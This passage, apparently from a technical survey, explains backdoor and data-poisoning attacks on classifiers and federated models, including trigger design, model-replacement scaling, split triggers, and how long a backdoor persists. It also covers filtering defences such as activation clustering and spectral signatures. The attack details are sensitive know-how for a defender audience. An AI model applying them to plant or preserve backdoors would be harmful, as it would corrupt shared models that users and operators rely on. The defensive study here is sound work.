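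Chen and colleagues used glasses to fool a face recogniser. They photographed five friends wearing sunglasses from five angles and tested the backdoor on one person at a time, using the other four people's photos as poison. With 20 real and 20 edited photos added to the training data, the attack worked on every photo of two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed on some photos even with 200 poisoned samples. The survey *Backdoor Learning* reports that triggers made only by digital editing can fail in front of a camera because angle and distance change how an object looks.

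Image-editing models now make such pictures easy to produce. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used one to add sunglasses to portraits and a small blue symbol above stop signs, then changed the labels. They discarded edits with visible flaws, so the pictures looked like ordinary photos, but the labels were still wrong and the added object was still linked to one label. The attack targeted federated learning and assumed that the attacker fully controlled the malicious clients.

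If the trigger is a natural property of the picture, the attacker doesn't need to edit the pictures. The survey describes an attack that gives a chosen label to every picture of a green car or a car with racing stripes. In the photo app, the attacker might label every document on blue paper as a landscape. These pictures contain no artefact to detect, and the only trace is that one recognisable kind of picture keeps getting the same wrong label.

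This has two drawbacks for the attacker. Honest users' phones also hold documents on blue paper, and the correct labels on those documents work against the backdoor. Ordinary users will set off the backdoor by accident, and their complaints may reveal it.

### Words and sounds

In text, the attacker can add words or rewrite the sentence. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A favourable film review can begin with the meaningless word "cf", or contain an innocent sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend." To backdoor a model that rates reviews, the attacker would label these reviews as negative.

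A filter can find a rare word by its rarity and an inserted sentence by its repetition, but a style is harder to detect because no single word identifies it. Zhou and colleagues' examples include changed grammar, exclamation marks in place of full stops, and an instruction rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English. To catch these, a filter would have to detect that one style appears with one label unusually often.

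To make a keyboard suggest a particular restaurant after "best pizza in town", the attacker needs many sentences in which the restaurant's name follows those words. Each sentence is ordinary English, and nothing in it is mislabelled. The attack leaves an unusual phrase repeated across many phones, but song lyrics, slogans and news events do too.

In speech data, the trigger can be a tone, a click or background music mixed into a recording. An attacker might add a short tone to recordings of "stop" and give them the transcript "go". This leaves a trace, because the same sound recurs in recordings with the same transcript. Speech systems often store 16,000 measurements a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz. At that rate, an ultrasonic trigger would be lost unless the microphone distorted it into a lower sound.

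### Poisoned samples with correct labels

Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who can supply training data but can't choose its labels. For example, the attacker can send the phone's owner real landscape photos that contain the trigger, which the owner then labels as landscapes.

Turner and colleagues first tried simply adding a patch to correctly labelled pictures in CIFAR-10. This mostly failed. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The calculation for w suggests that the model could already recognise the pictures without the trigger, so learning it would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

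The researchers solved this by making the pictures harder for a model to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small pixel changes chosen to make a separately trained classifier mislabel the picture. People still saw the correct object, but the model now needed the trigger to predict the label. During training, the model's loss on these pictures was low with the trigger and stayed high when the researchers removed it.

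Augmentation with random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner almost useless. When the researchers put the trigger in all four corners, the attack worked again, and augmentation increased its success. Augmentation therefore isn't a reliable defence. A messaging app that compresses or resizes pictures might also damage a trigger, but a defender would need to test this.

Turner and colleagues also tried a fainter trigger. Wherever it worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version worked essentially 100% of the time on the same model. Tests of a defence should therefore include stronger versions of the trigger than those in the training data.

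Later attacks improved the trigger. Narcissus uses a stand-in model to find a faint pattern that the model already associates strongly with the target class. The attacker needs examples of that class but not the rest of the training data. Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks makes a picture that looks like a normal landscape to a person but produces internal features in the model similar to those of a document with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data. A person checking labels would miss both attacks, so a filter has to rely on the pixels or the model's internal response.

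### Triggers for one class, and flipped labels

Most backdoors work on any input that carries the trigger, but a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from one class. To make the model mistake documents, but no other images, for landscapes, the attacker puts the yellow square on images of documents and labels them "landscape". He also adds images of people and food that carry the square but have their correct labels. These cover samples train the model to respond to the square only on documents.

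The square then no longer predicts the label by itself, and the model represents the poisoned samples more like clean ones. A tester who puts the square only on pictures of people will find nothing wrong, so a test has to try the square on each class separately.

Plain label flipping, the attack in the spam-filter experiments, uses no trigger. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. A filter can look for wrong labels, but users also produce them by honest mistake.

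### How success grows with the number of samples

The best-known measurements date from 2017 to 2021 and come from image classifiers trained in one place. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people and varied the number of poisoned pictures. The table gives the attack success rates for blended triggers:

| Poisoned pictures | Noise pattern, α = 0.2 in training and in use | Noise pattern, α = 0.2 in training, 0.5 in use | Hello Kitty, α = 0.05 in training, 0.2 in use |
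|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 53.7% | 97.4% | 75.4% |
| 230 | 74.7% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 577 | 75.0% | almost 100% | 99.6% |
| 1,154 | 93.2% | 100% | almost 100% |

The 115 poisoned pictures were about 0.02% of the dataset but would make up around a fifth of the pictures labelled as a typical target, because the dataset had only about 470 pictures per person on average. A defender should therefore check the poisoning rate within each label as well as the overall rate.

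Phones usually start from a finished model, which can make poisoning easier or harder depending on the pattern. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing face recogniser, the noise pattern needed just 11 poisoned pictures to reach 99.9% attack success, while the Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 to reach 92.7%.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Turner and colleagues found that about 75 patched pictures with wrong labels made a very effective backdoor. With correct labels and the pixel changes described above, 75 pictures gave a success rate above 50% for half the classes. A fainter trigger combined with augmentation needed at least 300 pictures. Li, Koren and colleagues tested six attacks on the same dataset, and four had a success rate of nearly 100% with 250 poisoned pictures. These numbers are close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues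 needed for language models in 2025, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks are so different.

The trigger also determines how much a filter helps. When Chen and colleagues blended glasses faintly into training pictures, the attack worked more than 90% of the time with every pair they tried, using 577 poisoned pictures. With 57, large purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. A filter that removed a random 90% of the 577 poisoned pictures would leave about 58, enough for the sunglasses but far too few for the black frames.

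### Twenty-five poisoned photos on one phone

Suppose a phone has 500 photos in its training data. 475 are clean: 120 of documents, 160 of people, 95 of food and 100 of landscapes. The other 25 are poisoned and labeled "landscape", so the landscapes album holds 125 photos. The poisoning rate is 5% overall and 20% in that album. Before training, the app shrinks each photo to 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in total). The yellow square covers 16 × 16 of them (256 in total).

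| Attack | Pixels changed in each poisoned photo | Wrong labels | What the owner would see in the landscapes album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on other photos | 256 (0.5%) | 25 | 25 receipts, faces and meals, each with a square |
| Faint noise on other photos | Up to 50,176 | 25 | 25 receipts, faces and meals that otherwise look normal |
| Clean-label attack with a faint trigger | Up to 50,176 | 0 | 125 landscapes, some perhaps a little grainy |
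| Plain label flipping | 0 | 25 | 25 receipts, faces and meals |

An owner who looked at 20 random photos in the album would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one misfiled photo in any of the three attacks that use wrong labels. The owner probably wouldn't notice the clean-label attack.

This check works only if an honest person looks at the album, which won't happen on a phone the attacker controls. If the attacker instead spreads the 25 photos over 25 similar phones, each owner has one misfiled photo among 101 landscapes, which looks like an ordinary sorting mistake.

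### What each attack leaves for a filter

| Attack family | What the attacker alters | What he must control | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a changed label | A small area and the label | Samples and labels | Wrong label, repeated pattern, strong internal response |
| Blended or warped trigger | The whole picture, usually also the label | Samples and usually labels | Usually a wrong label; sometimes a shared faint pattern |
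| Physical object | The scene or an edited photo, and the label | Samples and labels, and the object when using the backdoor | Wrong label, one object linked to one label |
| Rare word or inserted sentence | A few words, and the label if there is one | Text and any separate labels | Rare or repeated wording |
| Writing style | Grammar, punctuation or tone, and the label if there is one | Text and any separate labels | One style linked to one label or continuation |
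| Sound | The recording and its transcript | Audio and transcripts | Wrong transcript, recurring sound |
| Clean-label attack | The sample only | Samples that honest users will label as the target | Small pixel changes, unusual internal response |
| Source-specific trigger | Samples from several classes, labels in one | Samples and labels, including cover samples | Wrong labels in one class, weaker internal separation |
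| Natural property | The label only | Labels on one kind of sample | Consistent wrong labels on that kind |
| Plain label flipping | The label only | Labels | Wrong labels, lower accuracy in a clean test |

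## How a backdoor enters the shared model, and how long it lasts

A poisoned photo on a phone affects a federated model only through that phone's update, which the server averages with all the others. With 100 phones and equal weights, each update makes up 1% of the average. Suppose the yellow-square backdoor requires one parameter to rise from 0.50 to 0.53 (a real backdoor would require changes to many parameters). If one phone trains on the poisoned photos and sends an update of +0.03, and the other 99 updates cancel out, the parameter rises by only 0.0003. In a production round of 6,500 phones, it would rise by less than 0.000005.

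The attacker can respond by sending a much larger update. He can also send updates of normal size and wait, which works if the honest updates do little to counteract his.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues described the first approach, model replacement, in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). The attacker takes the current shared model G, trains a backdoored version X, and multiplies the difference by the number of phones in the round, n:

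update sent = n × (X − G)

The server divides the sum of all updates by n, which cancels the multiplication:

new model = X + (sum of honest updates) / n

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new shared model is almost identical to the attacker's. In the example, the phone sends 100 × 0.03 = +3.0, and the parameter reaches 0.53 in one round. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) simulated such enlargement on CIFAR-10, where a single attacker who injected one enlarged update brought the attack success rate to at least 90%.

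The enlargement also makes the attack easier to detect. If honest updates to this parameter lie between −0.2 and +0.2, +3.0 is 15 times the largest of them. Multiplying every parameter's change by 100 makes the whole update 100 times as long, so a server that compares lengths would find it immediately. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also describe model replacement as working within one or a few rounds but producing updates that are easy to detect.

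A defender can limit the enlarged update without detecting it. A clipping limit of 0.15 shrinks the +3.0 to +0.15, which moves the parameter by 0.0015. The attacker would need 20 such updates to reach 0.53, even if no honest phone pushed the parameter back. In Google's enclave system, phones don't send updates, so the attacker can't enlarge one.

### Rare inputs and repeated participation

An attacker who wants the model to put ordinary receipts in the landscapes album has to outweigh all the honest phones that hold correctly labelled receipts. The attack works better with rare pictures, such as tickets from one small ferry company. If one phone in 10,000 holds such a ticket, a round with 99 honest phones has a 99% chance of including no honest phone that has one. The honest updates in that round still dilute the attacker's update, but none of them directly corrects it.

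Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proposed attacks of this kind in *Attack of the Tails*. In one, they labelled pictures of a particular airline's planes as trucks. The unusual input is itself the trigger, so the backdoor works only on those inputs. But it is also harder to defend against, because an ordinary test set probably contains no ferry tickets, and a filter that removes every unusual sample would also remove the honest data of people with unusual lives.

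An artificial trigger such as the yellow square is just as rare on honest phones, so the attacker mainly needs to take part in enough rounds. In their main experiments, Lian and colleagues gave four of 100 clients the complete trigger and didn't enlarge their updates. With ten clients chosen at random in each of 200 rounds, about 80 of the 2,000 updates would be malicious on average. In a second version, the four attackers sent the same expected number of updates in 20 consecutive rounds. Across both versions, 57 of 60 models had an attack success rate of at least 80% when the poisoning stopped.

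This kind of attack can be slow. In *Federated Art Chase*, a 2026 study of federated fine-tuning, clients trained only the last part of an image classifier and kept the rest fixed. In one setting, the attack success rate rose from 27.3% at round 40 to 31.3% at round 50, when the experiment ended, so a longer attack would probably have succeeded more often. Clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than without the attack.

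Data poisoning alone can also put a backdoor in the shared model. *ProtegoFed* (2026) examined language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions. The shared model began to show the backdoor when about 2% of all samples were poisoned, and showed it clearly at about 10%. Both figures are far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for compromised clients, so they don't establish what happens when an attacker plants a few hundred samples among millions.

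### Splitting the trigger among several phones

Several attackers can also divide the work. In the distributed backdoor attack that Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed in *DBA* (2020), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. One phone might hold pictures with the top-left quarter of the yellow square, and another the top-right quarter. The attacker later shows the model the complete square. Xie and colleagues reported that a backdoor planted by four attackers with one piece each worked better, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one planted by a single attacker with the whole trigger.

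That comparison changed two things at once, because the distributed attack split the trigger and used four attackers instead of one. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with the complete trigger delivered by the same attackers. They made that comparison themselves in 875 simulated training runs, 20 of which did not finish. The runs in each set shared the same clients, data and client selection, which let them isolate the effect of each change.

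Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. When the researchers tuned both attacks equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Without equal tuning, splitting seemed to lower the rate by up to 56 points on some small models, but this drop disappeared when the attackers trained for longer on their phones.

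The researchers also recreated the original comparison with enlarged updates. After 100 further rounds without attackers, attackers who split the trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than one attacker who injected once, and four attackers with the complete trigger kept one 22.8 points higher. A lone attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The number of poisoned updates that reach the average therefore affects the threat more than how the attackers divide the trigger.

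Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. The original design puts four short bars close together in one corner. On CIFAR-10, the researchers moved them apart and measured the split trigger against the complete one after 100 clean rounds:

| Position of the four pieces | Advantage of splitting |
|---|---|
| Close together, as in the original attack | −9.6 points |
| 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
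| In the four corners of the picture | +16.6 points |

The corner layout also helped on traffic signs, but by less than three points. The experiment changed both the distance between the pieces and their position, so it isn't clear which produced the gain.

A defender also has to test the pieces of a split trigger separately, because a model trained on the pieces learns several triggers that each work partly on their own. In these models, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on the pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers for their use of this attack as a benchmark, and none had tested the pieces separately.

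Splitting the trigger didn't help the updates get past filters. On CIFAR-10, with three filters that inspect updates, the split trigger worked between 3% and 9% of the time, and the complete trigger between 9% and 28%. In the corner layout, though, splitting helped the backdoor survive repair after training. The researchers used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. The split backdoor still worked 58% of the time afterwards, compared with 35% for the complete one.

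These results cover small patches on small images, with five repetitions per configuration. The team added the corner experiments after seeing the main results, so the layout effect needs confirmation. The effect of adding attackers is better supported, because it had the same sign in every repetition.

### How a backdoor fades

A backdoor usually weakens after the attacker leaves, even though the remaining phones hold no pictures that directly contradict it. In the simplified calculation for the weight w, pictures without the yellow square left w unchanged, but in a real network, the parameters that detect the square also help detect other things, such as yellow objects and straight edges. The remaining phones keep adjusting these parameters to fit ordinary photos, which can weaken the response to the square. Models lose useful skills in the same way, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

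To measure how long a backdoor lasts, a tester has to stop all poisoning and keep training on clean data. A high success rate while attackers are still taking part says nothing about this. Twelve of the 19 studies in Lian and colleagues' review didn't report such a test. The review gives these figures for three attacks that were tested this way:

| Attack | Clean rounds | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
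| FCBA, on handwritten digits | 120 | 99.5% |
| FCBA, on CIFAR-10 | 120 | 79.5% |
| FCBA, on traffic signs | 120 | 57.8% |
| SATA | 100 | 86.7% (best of three runs) |
| CoBA | 100 | over 60% |

FCBA uses 14 malicious clients, each with a different combination of four trigger parts. In SATA, each attacker links its part of the trigger to the other parts during training, and in CoBA the attackers jointly optimise one complete trigger. The attacks' inventors measured these figures themselves and used different schedules, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks. But they do show that 100 clean rounds may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In a 2,000-round training run, 120 rounds are 6% of the total.

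How the pieces are divided among attackers also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Lian and colleagues gave each attacker two neighbouring pieces instead of one, so that the attackers' shares overlapped. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after 100 clean rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with separate pieces.

In Neurotoxin, an attack by Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), the attacker instead changes only the parameters that honest clients have recently changed least, according to *FedSurrogate* (2026). Suppose honest training recently moved four parameters by 0.08, 0.05, 0.002 and 0.001. The attacker leaves the first two alone and trains the backdoor into the last two. Later honest updates barely change those two parameters, so they overwrite little of the backdoor.

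The attacker can estimate which parameters to use by comparing the successive shared models his phone receives. This requires control of the phone's software, so an attacker who only sends pictures to strangers or uploads samples to an enclave can't do it. The choice of parameters may also look unusual to a server that can see individual updates. The attack's advantage isn't guaranteed. When Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin to their experiments, it did worse than a plain single attacker, though they warn that their version may be weaker than the tuned original.

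### When the attacker doesn't leave

All these measurements apply only if the poisoning stops. Pictures planted on honest users' phones keep poisoning the model until those users delete them or the app stops training on old photos, even if the person who sent them does nothing more. This continued poisoning counteracts the fading of the backdoor.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this competition between malicious and honest training ends in a simpler system, in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. A model owner asks one outside trainer at a time to carry out the next training step. A share p of the steps goes to malicious trainers and the remaining q = 1 − p to honest ones. The attackers need τ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which then survives π honest steps in a row and fails at the next honest step. Any malicious step before it fails restores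 it completely.

In the best case for the attacker, honest steps don't undo a half-finished backdoor. The researchers' formulas then simplify to

share of time the backdoor works = 1 − q^(π + 1)

This is the chance that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was malicious. In the worst case for the attacker, a single honest step wipes out a half-finished backdoor, so he needs τ malicious steps in a row. The share becomes

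A / (A + 1/p^τ), where A = (1 − q^(π + 1)) / (p × q^(π + 1))

Here A is the average time a backdoor survives once it works. On CIFAR-10, the researchers estimated that a small patch took two malicious steps to install and survived 27 honest ones. With those values, the formulas give:

| Malicious share of steps | Backdoor works, worst case for the attacker | Backdoor works, best case for the attacker |
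|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% of the time | 2.8% of the time |
| 1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |

The model learns the backdoor much faster than it forgets it, so an attacker with a modest share of the steps can keep the backdoor working most of the time. In a simulation where half of the 100 trainers were malicious and forgetting was the only defense, the attack success rate was 99.5% after 10,000 steps. The researchers then had the owner audit a random 10% of the steps, with a 90% chance of detecting a malicious one. Each detection cut that trainer's weight in future selections by a fifth. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.2% and added about 3% to the computing time.

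Audits directly catch only 9% of malicious steps, so most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which gradually excludes repeat offenders. The method is hard to use with phones because the auditor would need a phone's private data to recompute its work, and a punished attacker could return with a new fake phone. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary federated learning, where each round averages honest and malicious updates together instead of giving the whole step to one trainer.

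### Why a small leak can be enough

A filter reduces the supply of poison, but whether that is enough depends on how fast the backdoor fades. In a simple model of an averaged system, each round erases a share d of the backdoor's strength s and adds a fresh amount a:

new s = (1 − d) × s + a

The strength eventually levels off at a/d. Suppose the backdoor works once its strength reaches 1, and the attackers add 0.02 per round when there is no filter. The table shows when the backdoor starts to work (the numbers are invented):

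| Poison the filter removes | Backdoor fades 1% per round | Backdoor fades 0.1% per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | Round 69 | Round 52 |
| 90% | Never | Round 693 |
| 99% | Never | Never |

The filter that removes 90% is good enough against the backdoor that fades quickly, but it only delays the durable one. Anyone who stopped testing after 500 rounds would wrongly conclude that the filter had defeated both.

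Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, found this kind of delayed failure in their experiments and called it backdoor leakage. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 3% of clients malicious in each round and compared leading defences, including clipping, added noise and several filters. Most defences suppressed the backdoor at first, but the attack success rate eventually approached 100% with every one. The paper gives the length of the long experiments as 12,000 rounds in one place and 1,200 in another. If a filter stops nine in ten malicious updates and each round has three, about 360 still get through in 1,200 rounds.

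In the same setting, the model reached 99% accuracy on the digits before the attack success rate passed 1%, so stopping at that point would have given a clean and useful model. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor first. This helps explain why Li, Koren and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of their data, found that backdoors are learned quickly. Early stopping works only when the share of poison is small, and a model that has to keep up with new words or new kinds of photo can't stop training permanently.

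### Shadow learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model trains on every client's data without any defence and keeps training as the data change. It will probably learn the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, trains only on clients that pass a filter, and stops once its accuracy on the target label levels off. When the data for that label change noticeably, the server discards the shadow model and trains a new one.

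The backbone classifies every photo first. If it labels a photo "food", that label stands. The defender suspects that the attacker's target label is "landscape", so when the backbone gives that label, the shadow model's label is used instead. The backbone would label a receipt with a yellow square "landscape", but the shadow model should label it "document" because it hasn't trained long enough to associate the square with "landscape".

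For the filter, each client averages the model's internal activity over its samples with the target label and sends the average to the server, which discards clients whose averages are outliers. The researchers prove that this can cut the malicious share from α to a constant multiple of α³ under an idealised model of the data, with clean and poisoned activity well separated. For α = 3%, α³ is 0.0027%, though the constant may be large.

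With 15% malicious clients, the defence held the attack success rate on the digits to 0.7%, compared with 98.7% to 100% under the other defences. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 1.4%, compared with 76% to 94%. The protection weakened as the share of malicious clients grew, and at 45% the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 19% of the time. None of these experiments used the much smaller shares of malicious clients that are realistic for a large population of phones.

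The tested version of shadow learning also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. In addition, each client must send its average activity for the suspected label. When clients instead sent one average over all their samples, the defence worked only if they had similar data. When the digits were divided among clients as in the original data, which made clients' data differ, the attack success rate rose to 57% with 15% malicious clients, compared with 3% when clients sent averages by label. Sending the activity for each sample separately lowered the rate to 1% but reduced privacy further.

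The defender may not know which label the attacker wants, so the researchers train a separate shadow model for each candidate label and use those whose filters separate the clients most clearly. This worked on ten digits, with some loss of protection when all ten were possible targets. It would be manageable for a photo app with four albums, but hardly practical for a keyboard model, which would need a shadow model for every word an attacker might want it to suggest.

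### Methods that stop a model from forgetting

Shadow learning was designed for models that only have to perform well on current data. Some models also have to keep what they learned earlier, so their developers use continual learning, a group of methods that limit forgetting. *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters on phones, which constantly collect new data and have little capacity to store old data or retrain on it.

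Replay, the simplest of these methods, keeps some old samples and mixes them into later training. Other methods estimate which parameters mattered for earlier tasks and limit changes to them, or give each task its own parameters and freeze them afterwards. All of these methods could also preserve a backdoor. If a photo app keeps 200 old photos for replay and five of them are poisoned, the model trains on those five again at every update, even after the attacker has left.

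Whether a backdoor survives these methods depends partly on the attack. *BadGCL* (2026) tested backdoors in models that learn a series of tasks on graphs (data about connected items). In models that use replay or resist changes to important parameters, the paper's new attack was more effective than earlier ones and kept clean accuracy close to normal. The earlier attacks either faded badly as the models learned new tasks or damaged clean accuracy much more. With a method that isolates each task's parameters, the new attack kept a 100% success rate on every dataset, because later training never changed the parameters that held the backdoor. A photo app that adds a small frozen module for each new album would have the same weakness, although the developer could delete a suspect module and train it again.

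Attackers can also deliberately target the protected parts. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that places the trigger in the model's most stable neurons. Neurotoxin relies on much the same idea, but in this attack the developer's own method keeps the neurons stable.

Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, attacked a small network that detects intrusions in computer traffic. The network's training method protects its important parameters. They trained a second network to add triggers to normal traffic so that it affected those parameters much as clean traffic did. They then added the trigger to malicious traffic to make the detector classify it as normal. With triggers in 20% of the normal training samples, the detector's F1 score on this test fell to about 0.7. Its F1 score on clean data was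 0.91 in the paper's text and 0.93 in its table, compared with 0.94 without the attack.

The experiment shows that such a detector can be backdoored, but Salish and Kuniyilh didn't measure whether the backdoor survived later training. They instead cite earlier research in which replay and protected parameters preserved backdoors and even strengthened them. Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue on conceptual grounds that replay strengthens a backdoor even more in models that learn by grouping similar samples.

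The risk from replay is still easy to reduce. An app that filters only new photos will keep training on any poisoned ones it stored before the filter was added or improved. The app should therefore run each new version of the filter on stored photos too, and limit how long it keeps them.

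## Finding poisoned samples by the model's internal features

Without further assumptions, a filter cannot tell planted patterns from ordinary ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left every label correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. But cats in hats are plausible photos, so nothing in the data shows whether an attacker added the hats or owners photographed their cats wearing them.

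Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photo pushes an ordinary ImageNet model towards the answer "tennis ball" because of the pictures that class happens to contain.

Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about the attack or the clean data, and fails where that assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Some assume that the trigger is small. Others assume that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones, or that common features are enough to classify clean data well. The largest group assumes latent separability, which means that a backdoored model represents poisoned and clean samples differently in its internal features.

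### From activations to two groups

A neural network processes a photo in layers. The last layer before the answer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that describe the photo. In the photo classifier, one number might be high for sky and another for printed text. The classifier labels a real landscape by its sky and hills, but it gives a receipt with a yellow square the same label because of the square. The receipt still contains printed text, so its activations should differ from those of a real landscape.

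Filters that use this difference share a procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training sample through the model and store its activations in a late layer.
3. Group the samples by label.
4. Look for two populations within one label.

The procedure works only after the model has learned the backdoor, because training makes the trigger stand out. It also needs many samples per label, so it suits a photo app with four albums better than a keyboard model, which has a label for every word, including many rare ones.

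### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took each sample's activations from the last hidden layer and compressed them to ten numbers, because distances are less informative when they are computed from hundreds of numbers. They then split each label's samples into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

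K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The researchers tried three tests:

- **Relative size.** If 15% of a class is poisoned, the smaller cluster should hold about 15% of it. Clean classes usually split more evenly, but some split 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let a be the average distance to its own cluster and b the average distance to the other. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over the class, and a high value means that the clusters are well separated. Clean classes scored up to 0.11. Most poisoned ones scored higher, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
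- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and lets it classify that cluster. He then divides the number of samples that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poison.

The third test worked best. Across ten classes, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean clusters scored at least 3.54. However, the test requires training another model for each suspect cluster.

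When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the model's internal features achieved an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found all the poisoned samples in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews, where each poisoned review ended with the invented word "travelerthehorse". Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, to make the clean data more varied, hardly affected the results.

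All these tests used large amounts of poison, between 10% and 33% of the target class. Finding a few hundred planted photos among a million used to train a shared model would be much harder. The method also fails on natural triggers, which exist in models that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested it on such triggers and found that sets of pictures with and without them had overlapping silhouette scores. Many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with the triggers.

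### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each sample. For each label, the filter works as follows:

1. Average the activations r₁, …, rₙ of the label's n samples to get the mean m.
2. Subtract m from each sample's activations.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred sample in each row.
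4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − m) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

The defender does this for every label and then trains a new model from scratch on what remains.

The poison determines v if it lies far enough from the clean samples. Suppose clean landscapes have a variance of 1 in every direction, poisoned samples vary equally little around their own centre, and the two centres are 12 units apart. If a share ε = 5% of the class is poisoned, the gap between the centres adds this much variance along the line that joins them:

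ε(1 − ε) × 12² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 6.84

No other direction has a variance above 1, so v points along this line. The mean lies 0.6 units from the clean centre, so a sample at the clean centre scores 0.6² = 0.36. A sample at the poisoned centre scores 11.4², or about 130.

Tran and colleagues prove a general condition. If neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, the method separates them when

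(distance between the centres)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Clean and poisoned samples count as separated if some cut-off along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it. In the example, 144 exceeds 6 / 0.05 = 120, so the guarantee holds.

The condition gets harder to meet as the amount of clean data grows. With 250 poisoned samples in a class of 5,000, the centres have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and this rises to about 155 when the same 250 are in a class of a million. The filter may work at smaller distances than the proof requires. Even so, this is a serious weakness for a model trained on millions of phones, because Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned samples can be enough for a backdoor, however much clean data there is.

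In the original experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to the 5,000 clean ones in each CIFAR-10 target class. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. The filter removed all the poisoned pictures in nine of the 16 runs in the main results. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The filter did worst against the weakest backdoor. It missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures from an attack that had worked only 74.2% of the time before filtering. Those 57 did little harm, since the attack worked 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% on a clean model. But missed pictures could accumulate in a phone app that collects new data every week.

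Researchers still use and adapt the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines it for models of program code. Every attack configuration in the paper worked 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Counting the samples removed

Tran and colleagues' algorithm removes the 1.5 × ε highest-scoring samples from every class, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. It has to filter every class because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose.

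Take ten classes of 1,000 samples each, one of which contains 50 poisoned samples. If the defender guesses the number correctly, the filter removes 75 samples from each class. Suppose all the poisoned samples have the highest scores in their class:

| | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | 50 | 25 |
| Nine other classes | 0 | 675 |
| Total | 50 | 700 |

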